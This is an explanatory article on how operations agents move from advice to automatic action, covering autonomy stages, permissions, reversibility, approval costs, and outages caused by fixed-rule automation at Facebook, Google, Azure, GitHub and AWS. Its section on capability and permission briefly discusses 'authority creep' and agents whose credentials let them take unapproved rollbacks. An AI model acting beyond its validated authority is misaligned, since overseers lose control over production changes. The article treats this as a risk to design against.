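# How AI Agents in IT Operations Move from Advice to Automatic Action

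## What an operations agent does and how much it may do alone

An operations agent is a program that watches running computer services, investigates why they fail and, where its owners allow it, repairs them. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read error messages, write commands and choose which tool to use next. The work is older than these agents. Any company with a payment system keeps engineers on call day and night to deal with faults in production, the live systems that users depend on. The industry calls the use of statistics and machine learning for this work AIOps, a term the research firm Gartner introduced in 2016, according to a survey by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025).

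*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) points out that people apply the label "operations agent" both to a system that summarises alerts and to one that repairs hardware by itself. A mistake by the first wastes an engineer's time, while a mistake by the second can take a service down. The two differ mostly in how much they may do without human approval.

### An incident from start to finish

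Suppose a company releases a new version of its payment service at 14:00. The new version keeps data about every payment in memory and never throws any of it away. By 14:25 the service spends much of its time hunting for free memory, and payments that used to take a fifth of a second take three. The checkout page, getting no answer, sends its requests again. These retries add load to a service that is already too slow. (The company and the times are invented; Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, use a shorter example of the same kind.)

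At 14:30, a monitor detects that more than 1% of payments are taking longer than two seconds and raises an alert. An incident is a period in which a service is failing its users or is about to, so this one started some minutes before anyone knew about it.

The agent investigates using metrics (numbers such as memory use), logs (records of single events, such as an error message), traces (the path of one request through several services) and the list of recent changes. The alert may point to the wrong place, because retries and queues can make a healthy service look worse than the one where the fault began. Here, checkout may well show more errors than payments. Memory use has climbed since 14:00, which could be due to the new release or a rush of customers. But the company updates its forty copies of the service gradually, and ten still run the old version. Those ten receive the same traffic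 and their memory use stays flat, so a rush of customers could not explain the rise in the others.

The next step is to choose a mitigation, an action that stops the harm whether or not it removes the cause. Google Cloud's walkthrough of a simulated outage puts relief for users ahead of code repairs and lists the standard options: redirect traffic, return to an earlier version (a rollback), restart, or add capacity. In the payment service, a restart frees the memory, but the leak fills it again in about 25 minutes. Adding more copies of the leaking version gains a little time but costs money. A rollback removes the release, which is the root cause under Zhao and colleagues' definition: the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on. However, a rollback is slower than a restart and may also remove a security fix that came with the new version.

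The action is a command to the deployment system to restore the old version, ideally on one copy of the service first and then on the rest. A person or a program then has to check the result, because a reply that the command succeeded proves only that the old version is running. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete once the service meets its target again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. If payments are still slow ten minutes later, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete and the investigation resumes. A programmer can fix the leak in the code the next morning.

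### Five stages of autonomy

An agent can take over more or less of this sequence. The table shows who makes each decision at each of five stages.

| Stage | Chooses what data to look at | Decides on a change | Carries it out | Chooses the next step if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Person or fixed script | Person | Person | Person |
| Read-only investigation | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
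| Approved action | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| Bounded automatic | Agent | Agent, within a set permitted in advance | Agent | Person, once the permitted set runs out |
| Self-directed | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

At the advice stage, the tool recommends an action based on the data it is given, and a person decides and acts. For example, the on-call engineer pastes in the memory chart and the list of releases. The tool identifies the 14:00 release as the likely cause of the memory problem and suggests a rollback, and the engineer types the command.

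At the read-only investigation stage, the agent chooses what data to look at but cannot change anything. It compares the memory of old and new copies without being asked, and a diagnosis is ready when the engineer opens a laptop. A wrong diagnosis can still mislead the engineer, but it cannot affect production unless a person acts on it.

At the approved action stage, the agent prepares a change and carries it out only after a person agrees. How well that person can judge the change depends largely on what they are shown, and a bare "Roll back?" gives them almost nothing to go on. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed bundle in place of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the exact change, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the required checks, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the system, the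 triggers for reversing it, and pointers to the evidence.

At the bounded automatic stage, the agent acts without asking, but only within a set of actions that people approved in advance. The company might allow it to restart copies of the payment service, up to four at a time. The agent then restarts them at 14:31 and reports this, but it must still ask before doing a rollback, which is outside the set. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, calls such a set an "action envelope" and gives an accountable person responsibility for defining it.

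At the self-directed stage, the agent plans and carries out several steps, watches the result and changes course without asking. For example, it might restart some copies of a service, find memory use climbing again, roll one copy back, compare it with the others, then roll back the rest and watch the queues drain. Unlike a bounded agent, which hands the incident to a person when the permitted remedy fails, a self-directed agent works out another plan. There may still be tools it cannot use and a person who can stop it.

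Published schemes usually number such steps, but the numbers do not match. Zhao and colleagues use Level 2 for read-only investigation. Google uses it for action after approval, in a scale described in *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues (SRE, site reliability engineering, is Google's name for this work). In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues use A2 for advice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses A2 for action after approval and includes a disclaimer that its levels are not universal. The levels for cars are another scale. Stage names are safer because a level number means little without its scheme.

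### Capability, permission and authority

An agent's capability is what it can do well, its permission is what its credentials let it reach, and its authority is what it may do without asking. People often confuse the three when they discuss "autonomy", and the confusion has practical consequences.

Suppose the payment agent diagnoses 98 out of 100 memory leaks correctly, holds credentials that can restart or roll back any service in the company, and is instructed to ask before every rollback. Its capability is high, its permission is broad and its authority is small. Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil compare this to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs approval first. Low capability can also come with high authority. A ten-line script that restarts any process using more than 90% of its memory cannot diagnose anything, but it acts on production without approval.

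An agent is dangerous when its permissions let it do more than it is authorized to do. An instruction to ask first is then the only barrier to an unapproved rollback, and a language model can misread an instruction or lose it in a long session. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore want every agent to have its own identity and to receive access only on demand, limited to what the task requires. They warn that if an agent had a developer's standing credentials, one bad prompt could bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. Bilal and colleagues separate the tools themselves into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. An agent without execution tools can draft a rollback but cannot perform it, however confident its diagnosis. Malik describes a more gradual failure, "authority creep", in which a system starts to take actions beyond the scope that anyone has validated.

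### Reversibility and blast radius

Organisations seldom give an agent the same authority over every action. Google's AI Operator, for instance, needs approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agent may read data and edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories, but needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job.

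The same agent can do very different amounts of harm depending on where it acts and how many machines or services it acts on at once. Restarting a service in a test environment doesn't affect customers. Restarting one of a payment service's forty copies removes 2.5% of capacity for a minute, while restarting all forty at once causes an outage. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much of a system one action can damage if it is wrong. An agent's permission to act is therefore usable only if it specifies an action, a target and a limit.

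How much an agent may do alone also depends on whether its actions can be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* weighs five properties, which are how bad an error would be, whether it can be undone, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could shape the inputs. It gives reversibility the most weight because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". It recommends letting a program disconnect a production machine from the network without approval only if automatic restoration exists and has passed a test. Otherwise, a person should approve the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's change to a source-code repository, which a later change can reverse, with commands to an industrial chemical process.

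*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an action to be exactly reversible: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A rollback of the payment software can easily meet the first two, but it fails the third once a faulty version has charged a customer twice. A refund compensates the customer but doesn't restore the earlier state, because the customer has already seen the charge.

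Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased what someone else had written since. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look just as it had before the agent acted, but also destroyed a row added later. A check that only compares the result with the saved state would miss both losses. Rolling back software carries the same risk when releases are frequent, because going back past dozens of changes may remove the bug fixes and security patches among them, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues note.

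### The cost of waiting

Approval would be an easy rule if it were free, but the outage continues while the agent waits. A small calculation shows when the wait is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's chosen action is wrong, *D* the extra damage if it is, *c* the cost of one minute of outage and *t* the minutes until a person has answered. Acting at once costs *p* × *D* on average. Asking costs *c* × *t*. If the person would catch every error, acting at once pays when

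*p* × *D* < *c* × *t*, or equivalently *p* < (*c* × *t*) / *D*.

This example measures damage in minutes of outage, so *c* = 1, and assumes the engineer needs 12 minutes to wake up, read the evidence and agree. If a wrong restart does as much extra damage as an hour of outage, *D* is 60, and the agent may be wrong up to 12/60, or 20%, of the time. If the action could corrupt payment records, with damage equal to 6,000 minutes of outage (a little over four days), the limit for the same agent falls to 12/6,000, or 0.2%.

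This is a special case of a rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive in *Act or Escalate?* (2026): an agent should hand the decision to a person when the chance of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) traces its own version of this idea to classical work on the value of information.

The formula has several gaps, the first being that nobody knows *p*. An agent's own estimate of it is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while their implied estimates of it ranged from 76% to 97%. These were not operations tasks, but there is little reason to expect better calibration during an outage. A track record is a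 sounder basis, and a limit of 20% is easy to test this way. To claim a limit of 0.2% with 95% confidence, however, the usual statistical rule of thumb requires about 1,500 independent cases without an error, and a rare fault may never occur that often.

Reviewers also miss errors. If the reviewer catches a share *k* of them, the condition becomes *k* × *p* × *D* < *c* × *t*, so with an engineer who catches half, the first limit rises from 20% to 40%. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* assumes a helper who is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. With the costs in that paper, a robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because the expected cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

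*k* also changes, because frequent approvals make people complacent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than letting well-bounded actions run automatically and auditing a sample of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls the problem "approval fatigue" and proposes blocking dangerous actions outright, allowing low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person. Engineers who don't have to approve every restart are more likely to read a request for a rollback.

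Errors can also compound, since an agent may base its next action on a mistake that nobody reviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost per action as *T*(*a*) = *c*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + *h* × *a*(1 + *βa*), where *a* is the share of actions left unreviewed, *c*ᵣ is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before compounding, and *β* is how strongly errors compound. If *β* = 0, the best policy is to review everything when *h* exceeds *c*ᵣ and nothing otherwise. If errors compound, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the book's illustration, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% when *h* is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when *h* is 0.8 of it. The parameters are assumptions, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

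Two more simplifications matter for the payment service. The first is treating every minute of waiting as equally harmful. Retries pile up, so the twelfth minute does more harm than the first, which favours acting early. The second is treating acting and asking as alternatives. The agent can start restarting copies immediately, four at a time, and request approval for the rollback in the same minute. After the restart, the memory takes about 25 minutes to fill again, and the engineer needs 12 to respond.

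## Automatic repair by fixed rules, and the outages it spread

Software was repairing production systems without human approval long before language models could interpret error logs. The older tools follow fixed rules in which people specify in advance what action each alert triggers, and a program carries it out. These tools are therefore at the bounded automatic stage, although they have no understanding of the faults they repair.

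### Facebook's repair service

A Facebook engineer began writing repair scripts in spare moments because the company's infrastructure was growing too fast for people to handle small, repetitive outages by hand. The engineer used the time the scripts saved to write better ones, and eventually the team made this work a full-time job. It led to Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR), which Facebook described in *Making Facebook Self-Healing* (2011).

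FBAR continuously checks the monitoring system for new alerts, selects repairs for each one and queues them. It then runs small repair programs in a set order. These programs can read a machine's hardware data, switch its power, run commands on it and change its entry in the site-wide configuration database. If a web server's hard drive fails, the first program confirms and classifies the damage. FBAR then takes the machine out of service and flags it for a new drive. After a technician swaps the drive and marks the machine as repaired, FBAR checks it and returns it to service.

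In 2011 two engineers maintained FBAR, which managed more than half of Facebook's infrastructure and, by the company's estimate, did the work of about 200 full-time system administrators. Facebook also reported large gains in reliability but gave no figures. *Fail at Scale*, an article in ACM Queue, provides some indirect evidence. In one six-month period at Facebook, the only weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees review each other's work. The article attributes this to infrastructure that largely repairs itself after machine failures, so that incidents come mostly from people making changes. However, plenty of spare machines would produce the same pattern for a while, even without repairs.

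Facebook seems never to have formally decided to give FBAR its authority. The engineer wrote that Facebook had little bureaucracy and quickly adopted whatever worked. Other teams then wrote repair programs for the services they ran, so people who knew each service chose which actions to permit.

Later accounts describe the limits more clearly. Facebook (2020) describes a series of increasingly invasive repairs. If FBAR fails, a tool called Cyborg can upgrade low-level software or reinstall the machine, and if that fails, a technician gets a ticket. A rate limit caps how many servers can be under repair at once. Meta (2021), as the company is now called, also describes a blocklist of events FBAR must not act on and further checks on the machine before a repair starts.

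A repair that is safe for one machine can still be unsafe for a whole rack. In a later post on rack maintenance, Facebook explained that running the single-machine routine on many machines failed in two ways. When FBAR took machines out one after another, it could loop forever by replacing one with a neighbour from the same rack that was also due to come out. When it took them out all at once, each job found a replacement, but together the jobs used up the service's capacity. Engineers therefore added a check that takes the full list of affected servers and tests whether the others can carry the load. If they can't, the automation stops and people take over. Facebook also switched the automation off for some services while they were degraded.

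Fixed rules cover only the faults somebody anticipated. New hardware at Facebook brought failures that had no rule or the wrong one, and technicians had to diagnose them. The company trained a machine-learning model on past repairs to suggest the next one, and set a confidence threshold for each action by weighing the harm of a wrong prediction against the benefit of a right one. The same trade-off between error and delay determines when an agent should ask. By 2021, a system called RepairBrain could choose a hardware repair using either a written rule or the model's prediction.

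### Google's stages of automation and the erased disks

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) divides the development of automation into five stages, using database failover as the example. In a failover, another copy of a database takes over as the primary, the copy that accepts new data.

1. A person does the failover by hand.
2. An engineer keeps a script for it in a home directory.
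3. The script becomes part of a general failover tool that everyone uses.
4. The database ships with its own failover script.
5. The database detects the problem and fails over without a person.

The middle stages are about who maintains the code, which matters because a script maintained separately from the system it acts on goes out of date when the system changes.

Google's advertising database reached the last stage because manual failovers were too slow. In 2008 the team wanted to move the database to Borg, a system that runs programs on shared machines and may move them once or twice a week. A manual failover took 30 to 90 minutes, but the team's reliability target allowed less than 30 seconds for each. In 2009 the team finished Decider, a program that completed failovers within that limit 95% of the time. Developers also had to change every application that used the database so that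 it could tolerate a sudden failover.

The same chapter describes how automation erased a storage cluster. Engineers had configured the cluster's twelve-disk machines to leave the first disk unused for speed. A year later, a program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up and was safe to wipe. It wiped all the data in the cluster at once, but Google had live copies elsewhere.

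Google's *Emergency Response* describes another erasure, which affected small server installations around the world. During a routine test, the automation received two requests in a row to shut down the same installation. On the second, it looked up the machines in the rack and got an empty result. It used that result to filter the machine database, but an empty filter matched everything, so it queued the machines in all such installations for disk erasure. The engineers on call disabled all of the team's automation. Within an hour they had moved user traffic to larger installations, which Google managed differently and which the fault had not reached. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days.

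Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe this incident alongside one in which a script for retiring network switches matched every load balancer of a certain type because the underlying data had changed. (A load balancer spreads incoming requests over many servers.) The root causes differed, but in both cases a program selected far too many machines and nothing capped the number.

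Google put the cap outside the automation. Before acting, a program sends the target and the intended action to a central service, which answers yes or no with a reason. One example rule allows at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers of that type to be sent for decommissioning in an hour. Under that rule, a script that wrongly matched all of them would need about 100 hours to finish, long enough for somebody to notice the mistake. Another rule stops approvals if recent ones caused damage. Engineers can override the rules, but each override expires.

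### Azure, 29 February 2012

Microsoft's cloud, then called Windows Azure, grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000. In each cluster, a program called the Fabric Controller managed the virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. If a server broke, the controller restarted its virtual machines on other servers, a process Microsoft called "service healing". The controller relied on two simple helper programs, one on each server and one inside each virtual machine.

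Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* traces the outage to the helper inside the virtual machine. When a new virtual machine started, the helper created a one-year security certificate and set its expiry date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 that gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the helper could not create the certificate and quit.

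The helper on the server waited 25 minutes for contact, then reset the virtual machine and tried again. If a virtual machine that had never run customer code failed to make contact three times in a row, the rule was to report the server's hardware as faulty, because a software problem should have produced an error message. The controller then marked the server for human investigation and restarted its virtual machines on other servers. There they needed new certificates and hit the same bug, and 75 minutes later the controller marked another healthy server as faulty.

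A circuit breaker, which stops automatic action at a set limit, contained the damage. Once enough servers in a cluster were awaiting investigation, the controller stopped service healing and software updates across the cluster so that people could take over. The bug appeared at 4:00 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February (midnight UTC). In clusters that were being updated, the breaker tripped at 5:15 p.m. Developers had found the bug by 6:38 p.m. At 6:55 p.m., Microsoft also stopped customers worldwide from deploying or changing applications, which it had never done before.

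The automation wrongly treated silence as a sign of broken hardware. Unlike a hardware fault, this one moved with the virtual machine, so every repair carried it to another server. The circuit breaker worked because it counted servers and did not depend on the diagnosis being correct, but it could not act sooner because the first server took 75 minutes to be counted. Microsoft promised to distinguish software faults from hardware faults and to detect faults faster. Its list of follow-up work contains no lasting restriction on service healing, so the automation lost its authority to act only during the incident.

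The engineers then caused a second outage. The team decided to return seven partly updated clusters to an older version of the server's helper. After testing it on one server, they sent it to every server in the seven clusters at once, skipping the usual gradual rollout. The package contained an incompatible network component, and the test had not covered network connections. At 2:47 a.m. every virtual machine in those clusters went offline, including the healthy ones.

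### GitHub, 21 October 2018

GitHub, which hosts software projects, stored data such as comments and user accounts in databases with a primary and many copies. A program called Orchestrator, which ran in several locations, handled failover. The locations chose a leader by majority vote, so a location cut off from the rest could not take charge.

At 22:52 UTC, routine replacement of faulty network equipment cut off GitHub's main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds. During the break, Orchestrator's machines on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud formed a majority and started to make West Coast databases the new primaries, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018). When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast databases.

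The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest clusters. The West Coast databases were collecting changes that the East Coast didn't have, and switching back would have lost some of those newer changes. But if the West Coast databases stayed in use, most database calls from the East Coast applications had to cross the country, and the delay was too long for many of them to work properly.

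Engineers decided to protect the data even though this made the outage longer. They paused some features, restored terabytes of data from backups and had all primaries back on the East Coast by 11:12 the next morning. They then had to wait for the copies to catch up and work through a backlog that included more than five million notifications to other systems. Users had degraded service for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the network break.

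GitHub said that Orchestrator "behaved as configured". The majority vote also worked, preventing two leaders from acting at once. The mistake was to assume that any healthy copy could serve as primary, however far it was from the applications. Google's advertising team had rewritten its applications to tolerate failover, but GitHub had not prepared its own for a primary on the other coast, and no limit in Orchestrator prevented it from choosing one there.

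A short delay might also have helped. If Orchestrator had to wait one minute before any move across the country, the wait would add a minute of outage when the move was necessary, but save 1,451 minutes of degraded service when it was a mistake like this one. If a degraded minute is as bad as a minute of full outage, acting at once is better only if fewer than one move in about 1,450 is a mistake. If a degraded minute is a tenth as bad, the limit is about one in 145.

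GitHub responded by barring Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions, but left failover within a region automatic. In August 2026, during a migration to another region, GitHub was moving primaries in scheduled failovers and leaving the more complex ones until later (GitHub, 2026).

### AWS, October 2025

DynamoDB is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs connect to it by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the name into the network addresses of load balancers. Each region has hundreds of load balancers and their capacity changes constantly, so AWS automated updates to the DNS records. A program called the Planner writes plans that list the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

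AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two Enactors emptied the record for the Northern Virginia region:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it to DynamoDB's various addresses. It ran into unusually long delays, for which AWS gives no underlying cause.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
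3. The slow Enactor reached the main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
4. The fast Enactor ran its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the old plan that was now in use, and the regional address had no network addresses left.
5. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

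The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and manually restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

The automation relied on two wrong assumptions: that a check stays valid however long the work takes, and that an old plan is no longer in use. It didn't check again at the moment of writing, and nothing stopped it from deleting the plan in use. DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that each update confirmed in a single transaction that the Enactor still held the lock for that address. But an Enactor could hold the lock and still apply an old plan.

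The incident continued after DynamoDB recovered. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them and tried to renew every lost registration. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no runbook (a set of steps for handling a known kind of incident) for this. Engineers eventually cleared the queues by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system.

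Another automatic repair, in AWS's Network Load Balancer service, then made the outage worse. Network settings were reaching new servers late, so the service ran health checks on servers that were not yet connected. The checks failed even when the equipment was healthy, and the service removed capacity, then restored it when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered automatic failover away from entire zones, which removed more capacity. As in Azure, the rule treated a failed check as proof of a broken machine. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the automatic failover, which ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered.

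AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protections before turning them back on. The load balancers kept their automatic failover, but AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

### What a reasoning agent would change

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that Google's services have become too complex for traditional fixed-rule automation to handle fully. An agent that could investigate using data from the whole fleet would probably have avoided the Azure misdiagnosis. The failures started at midnight UTC, in many clusters at once and only in newly created virtual machines, which is not how hardware fails. The helper on each server had information only about its own virtual machines. Given the same information, three starts with no response and no error message, a language model might also have diagnosed a hardware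 fault.

In the GitHub failover, Orchestrator's configuration did not include the fact that the applications could not work with a distant primary. An agent could have learned this by testing the delay, or by reading design documents if they existed. GitHub wrote that passing on the reasons behind old decisions was becoming harder as it grew. A slow agent might also have avoided the problem, because the network was back within a minute. But the same slowness could make an agent unsuitable for Google's advertising database, which had 30 seconds for an entire failover.

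An agent would also be vulnerable to the AWS fault, and could make it more likely. If it spends several minutes on a diagnosis between reading a system's state and changing it, its information has more time to go out of date. Better reasoning does not reliably prevent this, because the state can change after the agent last checks it. The system that receives the change therefore has to reject it if the information it was based on is no longer true.

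Whether an agent would have prevented Google's disk erasure depends on what its tools return. If the agent asks a tool to shut down one rack and the tool returns only "done", the agent can't detect an empty filter later in the process. If the tool first reports that the request covers every small installation in the world, the agent would probably stop, but so would a fixed rule that limits the size of a request.

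Mistakes in fixed rules are also easier to correct, because they repeat exactly. Once Microsoft corrected the date calculation, that bug was gone. An agent may handle the same incident differently next time, so a correction is harder to test. This is a reason to keep limits that work without a correct diagnosis, such as Azure's count of suspect servers or Google's hourly caps, whether a fixed rule or an agent chooses the action.

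People ended most of these incidents by switching automation off and doing the work themselves. Google's book warns that operators lose this ability when automation covers their daily work, and that eventually there may be no way to do the work manually. AWS engineers could still make repairs manually, but the process was slow. Howard said the DNS records had long, machine-generated names, which were sensible as long as only programs read them but slowed the engineers who had to repair the records at night.

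## Automatic indexing and virtual-machine repair at Microsoft

In 2012, Azure's service healing repeated the same repair whether or not it helped. Microsoft later built two services that measure the effects of their actions and use the results to decide what to do next. One creates and removes indexes in customers' databases. The other, Narya, protects virtual machines on servers that are likely to fail.

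### Automatic indexing in Azure SQL Database

Azure SQL Database is a service in which Microsoft runs databases for its customers. An index is a sorted copy of part of a table, and it speeds up some queries. For example, it lets the database find all payments by one customer without reading every payment. But the database has to update the index whenever the data in it changes, which slows down writes.

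The indexes worth having depend on how people use the database. SnelStart, a bookkeeping company, gives each of its thousands of business customers a separate database. These databases all start with the same structure, but the customers run different queries, and Microsoft reported that tuning each database by hand was not feasible. Without automatic indexing, a company like this would usually not tune its databases individually.

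Owners can review the recommendations and apply them by hand (the advice stage), or let the service apply them (the bounded automatic stage). They can turn on automatic creation and automatic dropping of indexes separately. The manual route can be riskier, because Microsoft checks the result and reverses a bad change only when the service runs the command, not when an owner copies it and runs it directly.

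*Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) describes how the service created an index at that time:

1. The database engine recorded which missing indexes would have helped recent queries. The service followed these records over a seven-day window and needed at least nine hours of data.
2. A model estimated the benefit of each candidate. If one new index could do the work of several candidates, the service merged them.
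3. The service waited until the database was using less than 80% of its capacity, then built the index.
4. For each query that used the new index, it compared processor time before and after. The "before" figure needed 12 hours of data.
5. If queries had become slower, it removed the index. It kept watching for up to three days, or until it had analysed the whole relevant workload.

The check now takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. The service also removes an index that brings no significant improvement. In an early release, Microsoft cut the time to react to a bad change from about 12 hours to an hour or less.

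The service has to measure because estimates made in advance are unreliable. In 2018 it could not predict how much a new index would slow down writes, and could only measure this after building the index. Predictions for reads go wrong too. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the serious slowdowns to one pattern. To match customers with their payments, a database can look up each customer's payments one at a time. An index makes each lookup fast, so this method works well for ten customers, but it works badly for a million. If the database underestimates the number of customers, adding the index can lead the database to choose this method when another would be faster. In one of the paper's tests, recommended indexes cut the total running time of 724 queries by 47%, but 46 of the queries became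 significantly slower.

By 2018 the service had drawn on data from almost two million databases. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reported that the service produced recommendations for every database in Azure SQL Database, applied them automatically for a large fraction, and significantly improved performance for hundreds of thousands. Wu and colleagues, citing that paper, report that the service reverted about 11% of the indexes it created because queries became slower.

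An error rate of 11% is tolerable for automatic indexing, though it would be alarming for database failovers. Under the earlier rule, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *D* < *c* × *t*. At this error rate, the condition holds as long as a bad index does less than about nine times the harm of waiting for a person to review it. A bad index that is removed within hours will usually meet that condition, and a good one may otherwise wait weeks for a busy owner to review it.

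The true error rate is probably higher, though. If an index slows down a report that runs once a month, the three-day check can miss the slowdown, and the service did not review an index again after the check. The check also has no control group, so a change in the data during the same days could make an index look better or worse than it is. Comparing processor time query by query helps account for busy days, which mostly add more queries rather than more work per query.

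### How the default changed twice

Automatic tuning became available in early 2016 as an opt-in feature. Microsoft made it the default from 15 January 2018 for servers whose owners had not configured it, and notified administrators so that they could opt out. In eWeek's *Microsoft Making Automatic Tuning Standard in Azure SQL DB in 2018*, the company said it made the change because it had learned from many early adopters, improved its models, and made the actions faster and safer.

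Two years later Microsoft reversed part of this. From March 2020, the service stopped automatically creating and dropping indexes by default on new and unconfigured servers, according to Microsoft's *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020). It still automatically forces a query back to the last method that worked well if the database switches to a new method of running it and the query gets slower.

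Microsoft gave no reason beyond "optimal database performance". One plausible explanation is that returning to an earlier method of running a query is safer than building an index. It adds no storage and no work for writes, and the database has already used that method. An owner who never asked for automatic tuning is also less likely to notice this change than a new index.

Microsoft still leaves automatic index creation off by default in Azure SQL Database but turns it on by default in SQL database in Fabric. In continuing research on the 11%, Wu and colleagues built a detector that looks for the slow-lookup pattern before the service creates the index. It outperformed existing machine-learning detectors. For future work, they suggest a narrower reversal in which the database ignores the new index for the one query it slows down, so that other queries keep the benefit.

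### Narya's choice of repairs

Azure used to act only after a server failed. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a server with a predicted 70% chance of failing. Azure did not act on the prediction, and 31 hours later the server crashed with 17 virtual machines on it. An automatic restart failed, and the virtual machines came back on another server 74 minutes after the crash.

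Narya, which went into production in June 2019, acts before a server crashes. It flags servers using 51 handwritten rules and a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of a failure within seven days. One rule flags a server after two internal processor errors in 30 days. About 79% of flagged servers turned out to have the suspected fault, and the predictions caught about 51% of such failures. Since about one flagged server in five is a false alarm, responding drastically to every flag would do a lot of unnecessary harm.

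Narya has a short list of responses:

- Block new virtual machines from the server, move the existing ones elsewhere while they run, and send the server for repair. Any that remain after a waiting period, usually seven days, get a forced move, which interrupts them.
- Block and move in the same way, but return the server to normal use after the waiting period.
- Block new virtual machines and restart the server's operating system while keeping the existing ones in memory.
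- Place new virtual machines on the server only if there is no better option.
- Do nothing.

Engineers put these combinations together in advance because letting Narya try arbitrary sequences could have interrupted many customers. Before Narya, Azure used the first response for every predicted failure, so the engineers could not learn what another response would have achieved. They tended to adjust the policy after individual complaints without checking whether customers as a whole were better off.

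For each type of predicted fault, Narya randomly assigns the flagged servers to two or more responses to find out which works best. A server flagged again for the same fault gets the same response, because two results from one machine are not independent. Narya then counts interruptions on the server and on the machines that received its virtual machines. It starts counting when it chooses a response, even if the response takes days to begin, so that interruptions during the wait are included. Once one response is clearly better, Narya uses it for every server with that fault, and runs a new comparison if interruptions rise again.

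The results often contradicted the engineers' expectations. For a fault called a Blobcache error, the old policy sent the server for repair after a week. Returning the server to use worked better, and doing so halved the interruptions from this fault. For a disk-controller error, engineers expected an operating-system restart to help, and it had done well in offline tests. In production, Narya tried the restart on 51 servers and it failed on all of them because the servers did not meet the conditions for it.

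### Shifting choices with a bandit algorithm

A randomised comparison may keep giving half the servers the worse response until the result is clear. Levy and colleagues therefore added a bandit algorithm, which increasingly chooses the responses that have worked best so far. The name comes from a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing which pays most.

Narya chooses responses by Thompson sampling. For each response, it keeps a gamma distribution over the number of interruptions per server, with shape 1 + *I* and rate 1 + *N*. Here *N* is the number of servers that got the response, and *I* is the number of interruptions that followed. For each new server, Narya draws one random value from each distribution and picks the response with the lowest value.

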